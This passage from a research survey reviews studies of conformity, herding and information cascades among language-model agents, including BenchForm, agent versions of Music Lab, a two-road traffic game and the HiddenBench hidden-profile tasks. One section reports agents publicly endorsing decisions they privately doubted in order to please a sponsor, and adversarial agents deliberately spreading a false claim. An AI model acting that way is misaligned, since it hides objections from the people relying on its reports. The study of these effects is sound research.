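Discussion can even make the final vote slightly worse in this model. A majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before they talk but 67.5% after one round, because all five have updated on the same set of answers and their mistakes are no longer independent.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. This holds for identical agents that all see one another. It also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, which rules out the benefit that Du and colleagues hoped for. If agents can recognise good arguments, right answers should gain more support than their numbers alone would give them. Only experiments can establish whether agents can do this. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round.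 This fits the theorem, but it could also happen if agents weighed arguments and found bad ones as persuasive as good ones.

Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to favour right answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer at any point kept it for the rest of the debate. On formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires the correct answers in advance, and some of the gain probably comes from agents having several chances to guess correctly. A practical version let an agent keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still just below that of a simple vote.

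Giving agents different personas does not reliably make debate more accurate than voting. In one test, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% by vote. On school mathematics, a similar team scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% by vote.

### Discussions that lower accuracy

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten kinds of three-agent group from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds, and the researchers compared majority votes before and after the debate.

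After the debate, all ten groups were less accurate on common-sense questions, seven were less accurate on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and four were less accurate on school mathematics. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The losses were larger in groups with weak members. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost about seven or eight points on all three tests, although Llama, the stronger model, was in the majority. A group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point.

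Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, which should have discouraged agreement for its own sake. Changes from right to wrong did not become less common, and in many cases they became more common.

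In all these experiments, every agent had the same question and the same facts. Discussion could correct the agents' reasoning, and copies of a model may bring up different things from their training, but no agent had private information to share. The case for voting therefore does not extend to hidden profiles, where an immediate vote would pick the wrong option.

### Six peers who agree

Agents in a debate can influence each other for better or worse, so other researchers have scripted the peers' answers to study conformity alone. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and tested 11 models on it. Each model answered alone and again after six other agents had all given the same answer. The table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong after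 hearing from the six.

| What the six agents did | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds | 14.7% | 24.4% | 28.9% |
| Gave right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one ("Trust") | 44.4% | 37.9% | 30.5% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one ("Doubt") | 69.9% | 26.6% | 30.0% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but in the Doubt version (the last row), the six agents are right in the final round, so a model that gives a wrong answer is disagreeing with them. Llama3-70B's 69.9% in that row is therefore better evidence of distrust than of conformity.

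In the study's Doubt version, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. The majority gave wrong answers in the earlier rounds and a right one at the end, while the other three agents did the reverse. The rate probably fell because the model distrusted the group less when only half of its members had been wrong before. The fall does not show that smaller majorities attract fewer followers.

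The Trust version comes closer to conformity in the ordinary sense. Llama3-70B gave the group's wrong answer 33.9% of the time after the group had answered one earlier round correctly, and 44.4% of the time after five. Part of this conformity may be sensible, because a source with a good record deserves some extra weight. Nobody told the model whether the earlier answers were right, but it could often have worked that out.

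Larger models were usually harder to mislead. With no earlier rounds, Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B. Asking a model to double-check its answer had mixed effects. In the Trust version, it cut Llama3-70B's errors from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen often switched to the majority's answer when double-checking.

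### Who the peers are

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether it matters who gives the wrong answer. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers, on nine tasks that included a text version of Asch's lines. When the peers were unlabelled, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials.

The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled its peers as members of the same group or another. The groups were either AI and human, two model families, or a meaningless "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Averaged over the three pairings, conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers were in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were not. The colour labels had the largest effect, cutting conformity to 4.2% when the majority had the other colour. However, models followed human majorities about as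 often as they followed unlabelled peers.

A careful reasoner would ignore a colour, because it is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to a majority from their own model family, though the average increase was not statistically significant. Such a majority's answer should count for less, because of the correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

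Asch's subjects made a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly. Soffer and colleagues added such an ally but found no similar benefit.

| | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority from the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Wrong majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference, but one from the opposite group strengthened whatever effect the majority already had. When the majority was from the model's group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to answer incorrectly. This may be because a visible split between the groups draws more attention to the labels. Dissent also had mixed effects in BenchForm. Breaking the unanimity of the six made a large difference to Llama3-70B, but one dissenter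 raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 40%.

These results come from models that had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked the models to reason in writing first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group labels disappeared. The remaining effect was that an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to a wrong majority from the other group to 3.9%. Agents that reason before they answer may therefore be much less open to this kind of influence, though developers sometimes turn reasoning off to save money.

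### Answers close to the model's own

The newest models also conform, at least when they have little reason not to. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill the gap in the same ten sentences 100 times to see how often it would choose each word on its own.

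For one sentence, about a surgeon surrounded by chaos, a model might usually write that she stays "calm" and sometimes that she stays "composed". The researchers then had the model choose from two such words and two unrelated ones. It chose first alone, and then after up to ten invented participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

With ten participants, the share of trials in which a model picked the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had often used that word itself. The share rose by 30 points for a near-synonym of the model's favourite word that it had never used, rose by 24 points for a word with a partly similar meaning, and did not change for a word with a different meaning. A single participant raised the share by 22 points for a word the model already used. Ten participants had almost the same effect as five on average, and a smaller effect than five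 on some models. The influence of Asch's majorities also stopped growing at about three people.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model astray through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. Their results are also consistent with a more reassuring explanation, which is that choosing the word everyone else prefers does no harm when two words fit a sentence about equally well. The models hardly ever followed the group to a word that changed the meaning of the sentence.

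For words that a model already used, the shift with ten participants varied widely between models, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Separating conformity from second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer after reading others' answers might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens.

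Five GPT-4o agents each answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers took 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed and had each agent answer them again under three separate conditions: seeing no other answers, seeing only the other agents' answers, and seeing those answers with reasoning. Each condition covered 5,200 agent-question pairs. In the results below, the first two columns cover the disputed questions, and the last two cover all 4,900.

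| What the agent saw | Changed its answer | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other answers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Hao and colleagues count a change of answer as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer when it saw the others'. More than a third of the agents changed their answers when they reconsidered alone, and a study without that condition would have counted many of these changes as conformity. Of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when alone, 960 (29.3%) counted as conformity.

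Even this stricter figure probably includes some random changes. The researchers had agents reconsider alone only once per case, and an agent that kept its answer that time might change it on a second try. The size of the correction also depends on the model. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing other agents' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

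### When following is sensible

Conformity in this experiment helped slightly more often than it hurt. Of the 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong. The other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

On the disputed questions, the agents' first answers were right only 36.9% of the time, so an agent that finds that others disagree with it should conclude that its own answer is probably wrong and reconsider. Whether it should adopt another agent's answer depends on how reliable and independent the others are, and copies of one model are not independent.

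An agent's accuracy also depends on how many of its peers have the right answer. In 49% of the cases where an agent was wrong and kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, none of the other four agents was right either, so following them could not help. When the researchers controlled what an agent's four peers said, its accuracy was 5.6% if none of them gave the right answer, 14.0% if one did, 61.2% if two did and 89.2% if three did. A lone correct peer had little influence, which suggests that a team may do poorly when only one member has a crucial fact, although the experiment did not give that peer any private evidence to share.

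Wynn and colleagues had found that agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their debates included questions that most agents had answered correctly at first, so more answers could change from right to wrong. The researchers also used weaker models and did not measure how often agents changed their answers without seeing those of other agents.

Choi and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents do not weigh reasons, but in Hao and colleagues' data, arguments did sometimes persuade them. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to one of those answers after reading the reasoning behind it. Of these changes, 30% corrected a mistake and 34% introduced one. In a separate test on cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, the model adopted a wrong answer presented without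 an argument 64.4% of the time, and the same answer with a plausible argument 87.0% of the time.

Simply telling agents to be independent is an unpromising remedy for conformity. In one experiment, researchers used information available before the discussion to predict which agents were most likely to follow others, and gave the top 20% a prompt encouraging independent judgement. Those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. Such a prompt helped only when the researchers used the correct answers to select agents that were already right.

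### Public and off-the-record answers

Deutsch and Gerard separated the two motives for conformity among people by letting some subjects answer anonymously. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach with agents in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. Two copies of a model played colleagues with different roles who discussed a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent wrote a public message and an answer it was told was confidential. Only the public message went into the shared conversation.

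The researchers varied the relationship between the two agents. In some runs, one agent had a reason to please the other, such as a sponsor's past support or a grant application that depended on the other's goodwill. The researchers never instructed it to agree. Ten models took part in 750 runs of five rounds each.

The agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8% of turns without such a reason and 39.9% with one. Background details that supported the agent's existing position did not have this effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. In one promotion case, the agent publicly supported the committee but wrote confidentially that "the evidence remains insufficient", and it gave its sponsor's influence as a reason for going along.

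Models vary widely around the average. The first column below covers runs in which the pressure came from a past favour, and the second covers runs in which it came from an expected favour.

| Model | Past favour | Future favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% |

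The confidential answer is another output, written for a different audience, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat it as the model's real belief. A model playing an ambitious employee may produce the private doubts that such a character would have in a story. The decisions had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that the public statements were worse, but it does show that an agent's public agreement may leave out objections it would state if asked separately. A team that records only public messages would lose those objections.

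Agents can also accept a claim privately without endorsing it publicly. In the experiments of *Believed but Not Said* (2026), some agents deliberately promoted a false claim in a group discussion, and the researchers privately questioned the honest agents before and after they spoke. With three such adversaries in the group, honest agents endorsed the claim publicly in 19.7% of turns but gave the false answer privately in 51.6%. One agent changed its private answer about a painter's birthplace from Amsterdam to Orchies but only asked about the discrepancy in the chat, so a reader of the transcript would have thought it still had doubts.

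## Herding and cascades in populations of agents, from 2024

Agents in a discussion can read one another's reasons, but an agent in a large population may see only what earlier agents chose, or a count of their choices. People are in the same position in economists' models of cascades, where they choose one after another. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, proved that one kind of agent always ends up in a cascade under these conditions.

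### A theorem about agents in a queue

Each agent in the theorem has two parts. A language model reads a piece of text, such as a user's posts, and assigns it one of a few labels. A separate program starts from the public belief, which is the probability that anyone could work out from the earlier agents' actions. It updates this belief on the label using Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Later agents see the action but not the text or the label.

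Under these assumptions, the public belief stops changing with probability 1 after a finite number of agents, and every later agent takes the same action regardless of its own label. The result also holds if each agent sees the labels of a fixed number of agents immediately before it, as long as it ignores those agents' actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues had found the same among people who could see one predecessor's signal.

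Suppose there are two possible answers and the language model's label is right 80% of the time. An agent's label can then affect its choice only while the public belief is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the earlier choices outweigh any single label. A model that is right 90% of the time widens the range to 10–90%, so a cascade needs stronger evidence to start. Jain and Krishnamurthy illustrated this with an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, whose labels were right 80% of the time. In two sample runs, agents had to decide whether a user was spreading hate speech. Both runs ended in a cascade, and one settled on the wrong answer.

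The theorem provides little information about how language models behave when they make the decision themselves, because here the model only reads the text and the program decides how much weight to give the other agents. A model that receives both the text and the earlier choices may follow others too readily, which would start cascades sooner, or trust its own reading too much, which could prevent them. Jain and Krishnamurthy also tested whether a single agent's choices were consistent with maximising some measure of benefit at limited effort, but their example was an agent that classified text by itself. Two large experiments have given opposite answers on whether real models lean too far towards others or towards themselves.

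### A trading game with private signals

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, using four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns buying it, selling it or passing, and everyone sees the earlier trades. Each trader also gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before each turn, every trader says what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal.

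Whether a trader should ignore their own signal depends on how the price responds to trades. In one version of the game, the price adjusts fully after each trade, so it already contains everything the earlier trades reveal, and traders should always follow their own signals. In another version, the price adjusts slowly because the market maker assumes that most trades are random. After a run of purchases the asset is still cheap, so a trader should buy even with a bad signal. Hansen and Lee added a version in which the price stays at 50, which turns the game into the ordinary queue, so a trader should follow the majority once it leads by two or more trades. The professionals did not play this version.

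| What the trader would do | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly | Models, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Follow one signal, pass on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Make the same trade with either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
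| Pass with either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.2% |

The models never followed the herd in any of the three versions. They ignored their signals in 9.4% of decisions (see the table), and each time they traded against the majority.

In the second and third versions, following one's own signal was often a mistake, though Hansen and Lee call it "rational". Following the majority would have earned more in 37% of the models' decisions when the price adjusted slowly and in 38% when it was fixed. The models missed these chances because they took little account of what earlier trades revealed. In about 63% of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One agent with a bad signal decided to buy at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30. But the price already reflected earlier sales, and combining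 it with the bad signal gives a value of about 7, so the agent should have sold.

In another test, the prompt told the models at each turn whether following the herd was optimal. When the price adjusted slowly, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions, while herding would have been profitable in 82%. When the price was fixed, they herded profitably in 44% of decisions, while herding would have been profitable in 51%. Average expected profit with the slowly adjusting price rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

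Hansen and Lee describe this as guiding the models towards maximum profit, but their prompt included an instruction to herd. The result is evidence that models will herd when told to, not that a profit motive makes them herd. When they instead asked agents to act as a professional trader or an automated adviser that maximises profit, the results hardly changed. Nova Pro did not herd in the slow version even when told that it should.

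How much the models relied on their own signals also depended on the signals' colours. The original game used white for good and blue for bad. When red meant good and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time, and Llama 3 sometimes followed the herd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned at length before answering, behaved much the same with either set of colours.

### Music Lab with 168,480 agents

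Hashemi and colleagues used the parallel-worlds design of the Music Lab experiment, with agents in place of human visitors. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

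The researchers ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models. One world had 1,440 agents who saw no counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each showed the titles in random order with their counts, and eight more of the same size showed the counts and ranked the titles by them. The 168,480 agents exchanged no messages, so the counts and the ranking were their only source of information about one another.

One measure of herding is the divergence between the recommendations in a world with counts and those in the world without them. If a song's share of recommendations is p with counts and q without, the divergence is

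D = Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over all 48 songs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. It also grows faster than the shares themselves move. Suppose that there are only two songs, each with half of the recommendations in the independent world. If the counts raise one song's share to 60%, D is 0.020. If they raise it to 80%, the share has moved three times as far, but D is more than nine times as large.

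The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level when counts were visible, and about four times when the site also ranked the songs. These differences are large, but they do not mean that songs gained or lost nine or four times as much market share.

The other main measure, unpredictability, compares worlds that ran under the same conditions. If a song gets 10% of the recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference is eight percentage points. Hashemi and colleagues averaged such differences over every pair of worlds and every song. If seeing the counts always led agents to the same songs, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be low. High unpredictability is therefore better evidence than high divergence that chance differences in early choices determined which songs became popular.

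On this measure, models that reason before answering were on average slightly more unpredictable than people, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. When the site ranked the songs, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

The next table gives two correlations for each group. The first is between songs' shares in the worlds with counts and their appeal (their shares in the world without counts). The second is between the choices of the first 30 participants and those of all later participants.

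| | Appeal, counts shown | First 30, counts shown | Appeal, songs also ranked | First 30, songs also ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

By this standard, success among reasoning models matched the songs' appeal at least as well as it did among people. Later agents' choices also correlated highly with those of the first 30, but this is not necessarily a sign of copying, because agents with similar tastes would choose similar songs anyway. Copying is easier to infer for Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's small models. When the site ranked the songs, the first 30 Gemma agents' choices predicted later ones almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal barely predicted them (0.12).

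Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, also diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 when the site ranked the songs and −0.55 when it only displayed counts. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index, compared with 11 for the others, so the data cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. The reasoning model GPT-5 nano diverged more than some models that did not reason.

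### Whether the crowd corrects itself

Hashemi and colleagues also used van de Rijt's test of whether the second half of each world's choices matches the songs' appeal more closely than the first half.

Among people, this happened in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when counts were visible and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the site also ranked the songs. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when the site ranked the songs.

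For some models, a change near zero may mean there was little to correct. GPT-5's recommendations correlated well overall with the songs' appeal (0.89 with counts and 0.82 with ranking). That explanation does not work for Gemma 3 4B. The worlds also ended after 720 agents, and the researchers note that a longer run might still have corrected itself.

The comparison with people is not controlled. Visitors to the original site heard the songs, played as many as they liked and downloaded ones for themselves, while the agents read lyrics, had to choose exactly four songs and recommended songs to others. Popularity is more relevant to a recommendation than to a download, because it indicates what other people like. The agents also herded less when they could open 12 songs instead of four. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that people would need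 to do the agents' version of the task for a controlled comparison. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model had the same songs and instructions.

People prefer items near the top of a list even when the order is random, but most of the models did not. Some of the human herding in the ranked worlds may therefore reflect where the songs appeared. If so, people responded less to popularity than the figures suggest, and the gap between people and models is larger than it appears.

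### Why the results differ

The difference in private information probably best explains the conflict. Each trader had a signal of stated accuracy and could turn it into a value with one line of arithmetic. The prompt also drew attention to the signals by asking what the trader would do with each one. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles had no private information except its assigned tastes, so the counts may have been the most useful information in the prompt. In the cascade model, too, people with weak signals have more reason to follow others.

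The music agents also had no correct answer to give up by following others. Choosing among songs may be like choosing between the near-synonyms in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study, where either word was acceptable and models readily followed others.

The feedback was also much stronger in the music experiment. A trading session had eight turns, while a music world had 720. The counts could affect each agent twice, when it chose which lyrics to read and when it decided what to recommend, so a small effect on each decision can build up. But length alone does not explain the difference, because adding more agents does not create a cascade if they ignore earlier choices. Hansen and Lee also ran 20-turn sessions with a slowly adjusting price, and the models still did not herd.

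The two experiments had no models in common, but differences between models are a less likely explanation. The trading models were older than most of the reasoning models in the music experiment, and Hashemi and colleagues found more herding among less capable models. If that pattern held here, the trading game would have had more herding than the music experiment, but it had less.

The two studies also define herding differently. Hansen and Lee count a decision as herding only if the trader follows the majority and would make the same trade with either signal. Hashemi and colleagues measure how far a whole population's choices move. An agent that opens a song because of the song's count adds to their measure, even if it had no opinion of the song to give up. Neither result therefore supports a general claim that AI agents herd more or less than people. Running the trading game without stating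 the signal's accuracy would help test whether the type of private information explains the difference.

### The same choice without copying

Agents can also converge without seeing one another's choices. In the music worlds without counts, the models' recommendations were more concentrated than people's downloads, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. The coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. The different tasks may explain part of the gap, but copies of one model are also likely to have similar tastes, even when assigned different ages and favourite genres.

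Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied this kind of alignment in a game where it makes the average trip longer. Every day, each of 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chooses one of two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so the average is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the drivers split evenly. The agents choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Each sees its own recent routes and travel times, and in most versions everyone also gets the same daily report.

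| Daily report | Median travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents chose the same road and stayed on it in all ten runs. They seem to have avoided the emptier road because they expected everyone else to switch to it, so it stayed nearly empty. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching if no one else did. When the researchers extended the runs to 100 days, none of the groups broke out of this pattern.

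This is closer to correlated error than to a cascade. When the researchers introduced the warning halfway through a run, no agent chose the road that had been less crowded the day before. The agents decided simultaneously, so they could not have been copying one another's response to the warning. It is not purely correlated error, though, because each agent's travel times depended on what the others had done. Even with no daily report, agents who had all been in the same traffic jam switched roads together the next day and caused another.

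The prompt may have strengthened the effect, since it asked every agent to consider how others might react to the same information. The warning had a weaker effect in the same direction on other models, adding about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reasoning had mixed effects. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes when it reasoned first, compared with 92 when it didn't. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Reasoning was associated with less herding in the music experiment, but it can also lead many copies of a model to the same self-defeating conclusion.

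Giving agents different information helped. Groups of 20 did best when five agents received the warning and the other 15 received only yesterday's travel times. Their trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with people in 12 rooms of 20. Their trips averaged 62 minutes whether they received travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently took the road that had been less crowded, and others consistently avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out. Of the agents that received the warning, 98 out of 100 took that road on fewer than one day in ten. The human and all-agent groups played at different times, and only the people could earn a bonus for short trips, so this comparison is not fully controlled either.

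Another 24 rooms mixed people with agents, with eight rooms for each mix. Everyone received the warning. The participants knew that some drivers were AI, but not how many.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People choosing yesterday's less-crowded road | People's travel time | Agents' travel time | Room average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
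| 15 | 91% | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

With ten agents, people almost completely offset the imbalance. With 15, there were too few people to do so, and the agents' trips took nearly twice as long as the people's. The average trip time for the whole group would not show this difference, which would matter to anyone who had an agent choose for them.

People seem to have adapted to the agents without knowing how many there were. In rooms with 10 or 15 agents, they took the emptier road more often as the game went on. But when asked afterwards what share of the drivers had been AI, they guessed 63% on average when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They may simply have stayed on a road when it was fast and switched when it was slow. The 24 rooms are weaker evidence for the effect of the mix than they might seem, because the researchers recruited for different mixes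 at different times and completed some rooms under rules they had changed after seeing early results.

### How one false statement spreads

In the road game, all the agents received the same message directly. A false statement can also start with one agent and pass through the others. Jain and Krishnamurthy describe a chain in which only the first agent reads the original evidence, and each later agent reads a text written by the one before it. If the first agent misreads the evidence, the rest have no independent way to notice the error. They show that this arrangement also ends in a cascade, even if each new chain starts with a new piece of evidence.

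Repetition can make a false statement seem better supported than it is. Suppose an agent reports a finding from a document, and such reports are right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Two other agents repeat the finding in their own summaries. If a fourth agent treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies the three odds together and gets 64 to 1, or more than 98% confidence. The correct figure is still 80%, because only one agent read the document.

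The agent that made the mistake can be misled in the same way. An agent shares its conclusion, another agent builds on it, and the first agent later receives the result as if it were new, so it counts its own reading again. Jain and Krishnamurthy call this "data incest". It can happen when agents work at different times and pass on conclusions without recording where they came from.

More connections between agents give a statement more routes to return to an agent that has already seen it. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues in which seven agents dealt with misinformation. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but ran a greater risk of being confidently wrong. Either double counting or ordinary conformity would have this effect. Hashemi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Flint Ashery and colleagues in which a committed minority changed the conventions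 of a population of agents. An agent that keeps repeating a false claim might have a similar influence, although a convention, unlike a factual claim, has no right answer to check.

To show that a false claim spread through a cascade on a shared message board, a study would need evidence that agents had information against the claim and set it aside because of how many others had accepted it. Finding that most of the agents acted on the claim would not be enough, because copies of one model could have reached the same conclusion separately, or the reasons in a message could have persuaded them.

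## The hidden-profile test for AI teams, from 2025

In a hidden-profile test, the experimenter hands out the facts, and so knows what evidence each agent had and can tell whether the agent set it aside. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the design from research on people and tried it on six language models with nine tasks. They tested 15 models on HiddenBench, the 65-task version they published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

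### Three ways out of a village

In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village among mountains and rivers who must decide where to evacuate everyone during a break in heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts about the three possible destinations, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
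| West City | A bridge leads there. Its hotels are ready with supplies. | The river is just below the bridge (agent 1). A dam upstream is about to release water (agent 2). |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. It offers shelter and volunteers. | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel (agent 3). The truck reported a fire blocking all traffic (agent 4). |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the driveway. | Nothing |

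The agents also know that most villagers can leave by car and that elderly people and children may need help on foot. Based on the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice because cars can't reach it.

It takes two private facts to rule out each of the other two places. A high river closes the bridge only if the dam also releases its water, and a fire that blocks traffic closes the tunnel only if the truck that reported it was there. Once all four facts are in the chat, the team can see that both roads are closed and the trails to North Hill are the only way out.

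A team that mentions both facts about the bridge but only one about the tunnel will probably wrongly choose East Town. Incomplete sharing therefore does more harm here than in the student-president task, where each extra merit of the best candidate moved the count a little. If each private fact has an 80% chance of coming up, independently of the others, all four come up only 41% of the time, so a team could share most of what its members know and still fail more often than not.

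Li and colleagues included the detail about elderly people and children to test whether agents would avoid an answer that sounds inconsiderate, such as sending frail people up a hill on foot. In the 2025 version, teams of GPT-4.1 agents chose North Hill, the correct answer, 3.3% of the time after discussion, compared with an average of about 28% correct in two sister tasks where the answer was West City or East Town. That fits the suspected bias, but the shared fact about the mudslide also counts against North Hill, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

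### How the agents talk

The agents speak in a fixed order for 15 rounds, which matches the average number of messages that people sent in a human version of the task. The usual score is the share of agents that vote for the right option.

The task is probably harder because the agents are told to write messages of only one or two sentences and aren't told that their facts differ. Li and colleagues deliberately didn't mention the difference, because agents that knew about it would simply ask one another for the missing facts. They argue that people and machines in real organizations often don't know what others haven't told them. That is true of some work, but a developer who splits a job among agents usually knows that each has seen different material, and can tell them.

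The briefing for the West City task also promises each participant a dollar for a correct answer and a second dollar if everyone else is correct too, and it adds that coordinating with others is critical. This may motivate people playing for money to get the answer right together, but a language model may treat it as an instruction to agree.

### From 200 candidate tasks to 65

Li and colleagues had a language model write 200 more tasks. They told it to give each task at least three options, one private fact per agent, and shared facts that make a particular wrong option look best. That option should still look best to an agent that knows only one of the private facts. Together, the private facts should leave only one possible answer, and removing any one of them should make the answer uncertain again.

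Li and colleagues then tested the tasks on GPT-4.1 and kept only those it got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and no more than 20% of the time when given one agent's facts. Fifty-seven of the 200 tasks passed, and the researchers added them to eight others they had written or adapted from studies of people.

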